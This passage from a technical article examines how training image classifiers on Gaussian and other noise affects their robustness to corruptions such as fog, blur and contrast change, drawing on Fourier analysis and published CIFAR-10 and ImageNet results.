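Fourier analysis describes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form edges and fine texture. In the earlier two-pixel example, the low-frequency change brightens both pixels and has variance 1.8, while the high-frequency change brightens one pixel, darkens the other, and has variance 0.2. Natural images also vary most at low frequencies, whereas isotropic noise has the same variance at every frequency. In the linear analysis, isotropic noise with σ = 1 would multiply the low-frequency weight by 0.64 and the high-frequency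 weight by 0.17, so the classifier would rely more on broad patterns.

Yin and colleagues found something similar in deep networks. They added one wave at a time to test images, always with the same length, and measured the error rate at each frequency. Ordinary networks made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on Gaussian noise were far more robust at high frequencies but less robust than ordinary ones at the lowest. Their accuracy on several corruptions followed the same pattern:

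| Corruption | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 76% | 74% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 43% | 68% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 42% | 68% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 42% | 52% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 44% | 36% |

Fog and contrast changes act mainly at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 77% to 83%, but the mean corruption error (mCE) fell only from 100% to 98%, because the error rate on fog nearly tripled. Motion blur removes fine detail, so the frequency explanation predicts a gain, but accuracy on it fell from 81% to 77%.

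Unlike a corruption such as fog, an attacker can also adapt to the change in the classifier. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an adversarially trained network shifted towards low frequencies, so a classifier that ignores fine detail is still vulnerable to attack.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Even if isotropic noise has the wrong frequencies for fog, training on noise with the right ones may not help. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes CIFAR-10 images at each frequency, then trained a network on random noise with the same strengths. This made the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but accuracy on fog fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest severity and from 74% to 46% at the worst.

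Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images carry most of their content at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast changes as harder to achieve with data augmentation.

The covariance also leaves out how a corruption depends on the image. Suppose a loss of contrast moves every feature 70% of the way towards its average. In the two-feature example the averages are zero, so an input x becomes 0.3x. The undefended linear classifier gives the same answers, so its accuracy stays at 98.7%. Independent noise with the same covariance as these changes would reduce its accuracy to 87.0%. Fog also depends on the image beneath it, so random waves with the right strengths may imitate it poorly.

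More varied training worked better. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, raised accuracy on fog to 95% and average accuracy to 86%, with an mCE of 64%, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast edits. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added waves of different frequencies to AugMix and found much lower sensitivity across all frequency ranges. But variety did not always help much with an unseen corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on every corruption in the benchmark except fog, its accuracy on fog was 90.6%, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training.

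### Similarity between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether new training methods produced general robustness or happened to resemble the benchmark. They described each image change by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a trained network. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

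$$\min_{a}\;\lVert f(a) - \bar f_c\rVert$$

where f(a) is the effect of one sampled training change and f̄_c is the average effect of the corruption. The formula uses the closest of 100,000 samples because a network needs only a few similar examples. In one test, they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

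One study trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training edits to the corruption was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer mistakes when the edits resembled the corruption. The resemblance need not be obvious, since overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and training on these overlays made networks more robust to it.

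Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, choosing severities that made it as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| Learned noise of Rusak and colleagues, 3×3 | 48.8% | 53.9% |
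| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |

Patch noise's advantage shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1, and learned noise's from 9.3 to 3.8. Most of the remaining 3.8 points came from one corruption that was itself a kind of noise. On the other nine, learned noise's average advantage was only 0.6 points, and it made the network worse on six of them, including brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. AugMix kept more of its gain, probably because it covers more kinds of change. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new benchmark.

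### How far the results conflict

Wang and colleagues concluded, more optimistically, that a defender does not need to know the precise distribution of the noise. They trained a small MNIST network on Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and it did reasonably well when tested on uniform noise. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used uniform noise throughout and varied only its size. The noise limits are apparently in standardised units, where 0.157 is about 8 brightness levels and 0.5 is about 25.

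| Test noise | No training noise | Trained with ±0.157 | Trained with ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| ±0.157 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% |
| ±0.5 | 57.6% | 76.0% | 89.9% |

Noise of the matched size did best in every row. Noise that was too large lowered the score by about 4 points, and noise that was too small lowered it by 14. Wang and colleagues therefore advise covering all the changes that might matter, which still requires some idea of what those changes are.

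Other results support transfer between noise distributions. In the experiments of Rusak and colleagues, the amounts of Gaussian and uniform noise needed to cause a mistake differed by less than 1% for every network. This is plausible because a network adds up values from many pixels. If the noise on each pixel is independent and has finite variance, the total is roughly Gaussian whatever the original distribution. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* trains networks to give similar outputs for clean images and copies with Gaussian noise of random size. It reports improvements of 4.2% to 18.4% over other methods on noise corruptions not used in training.

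Even independent pixel noise can be hard to withstand if someone optimises its distribution. Noise from a generator trained against the σ = 0.5 network needed a median length of 32 to cause a mistake, compared with 75 for Gaussian noise.

These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because training on one kind of pixel noise can make a network more robust to another kind without making it more robust to fog. Wang and colleagues changed the distribution or size of pixel noise, whereas Yin and colleagues and Mintun and colleagues also tested fog, blur and other changes with spatial structure. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure places patch noise close to the benchmark's noise corruptions, so it also predicts that robustness will transfer between kinds of noise.

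Studies disagree more sharply about how much Gaussian noise helps against corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues found a gain of 4.8 points on these corruptions in ImageNet-C, but Yin and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.3 points across the nine they tested on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues used a fixed σ of 0.5 and kept half of each batch clean, while Yin and colleagues drew σ between 0 and 0.4 for every image. The two studies also differed in their test corruptions and image compression, so the cause of the disagreement is uncertain.

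### Clean data or the expected corruption

None of these experiments trained on noise with the covariance of clean images. Such noise can be computed from the original photographs alone, whereas fitting noise to an expected corruption requires measuring how that corruption, such as fog or blur, changes an image. The evidence that training helps when the noise resembles the test corruption therefore supports fitting noise to the expected corruption. Preble and colleagues' hidden-layer results also support this, since noise measured from one corruption seldom helped against a dissimilar one.

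The fog experiment comes closest to testing matched noise, because fog and natural images are both strongest at low frequencies. Its failure is a reason to doubt that matched noise would help deep networks with such corruptions, although the two spectra are not identical. The covariance of clean photographs also can't be used to predict which corruption to expect, since it is the same whether later images will contain sensor noise or fog. The type of corruption matters because Gaussian training noise helped with sensor noise but hurt with fog.
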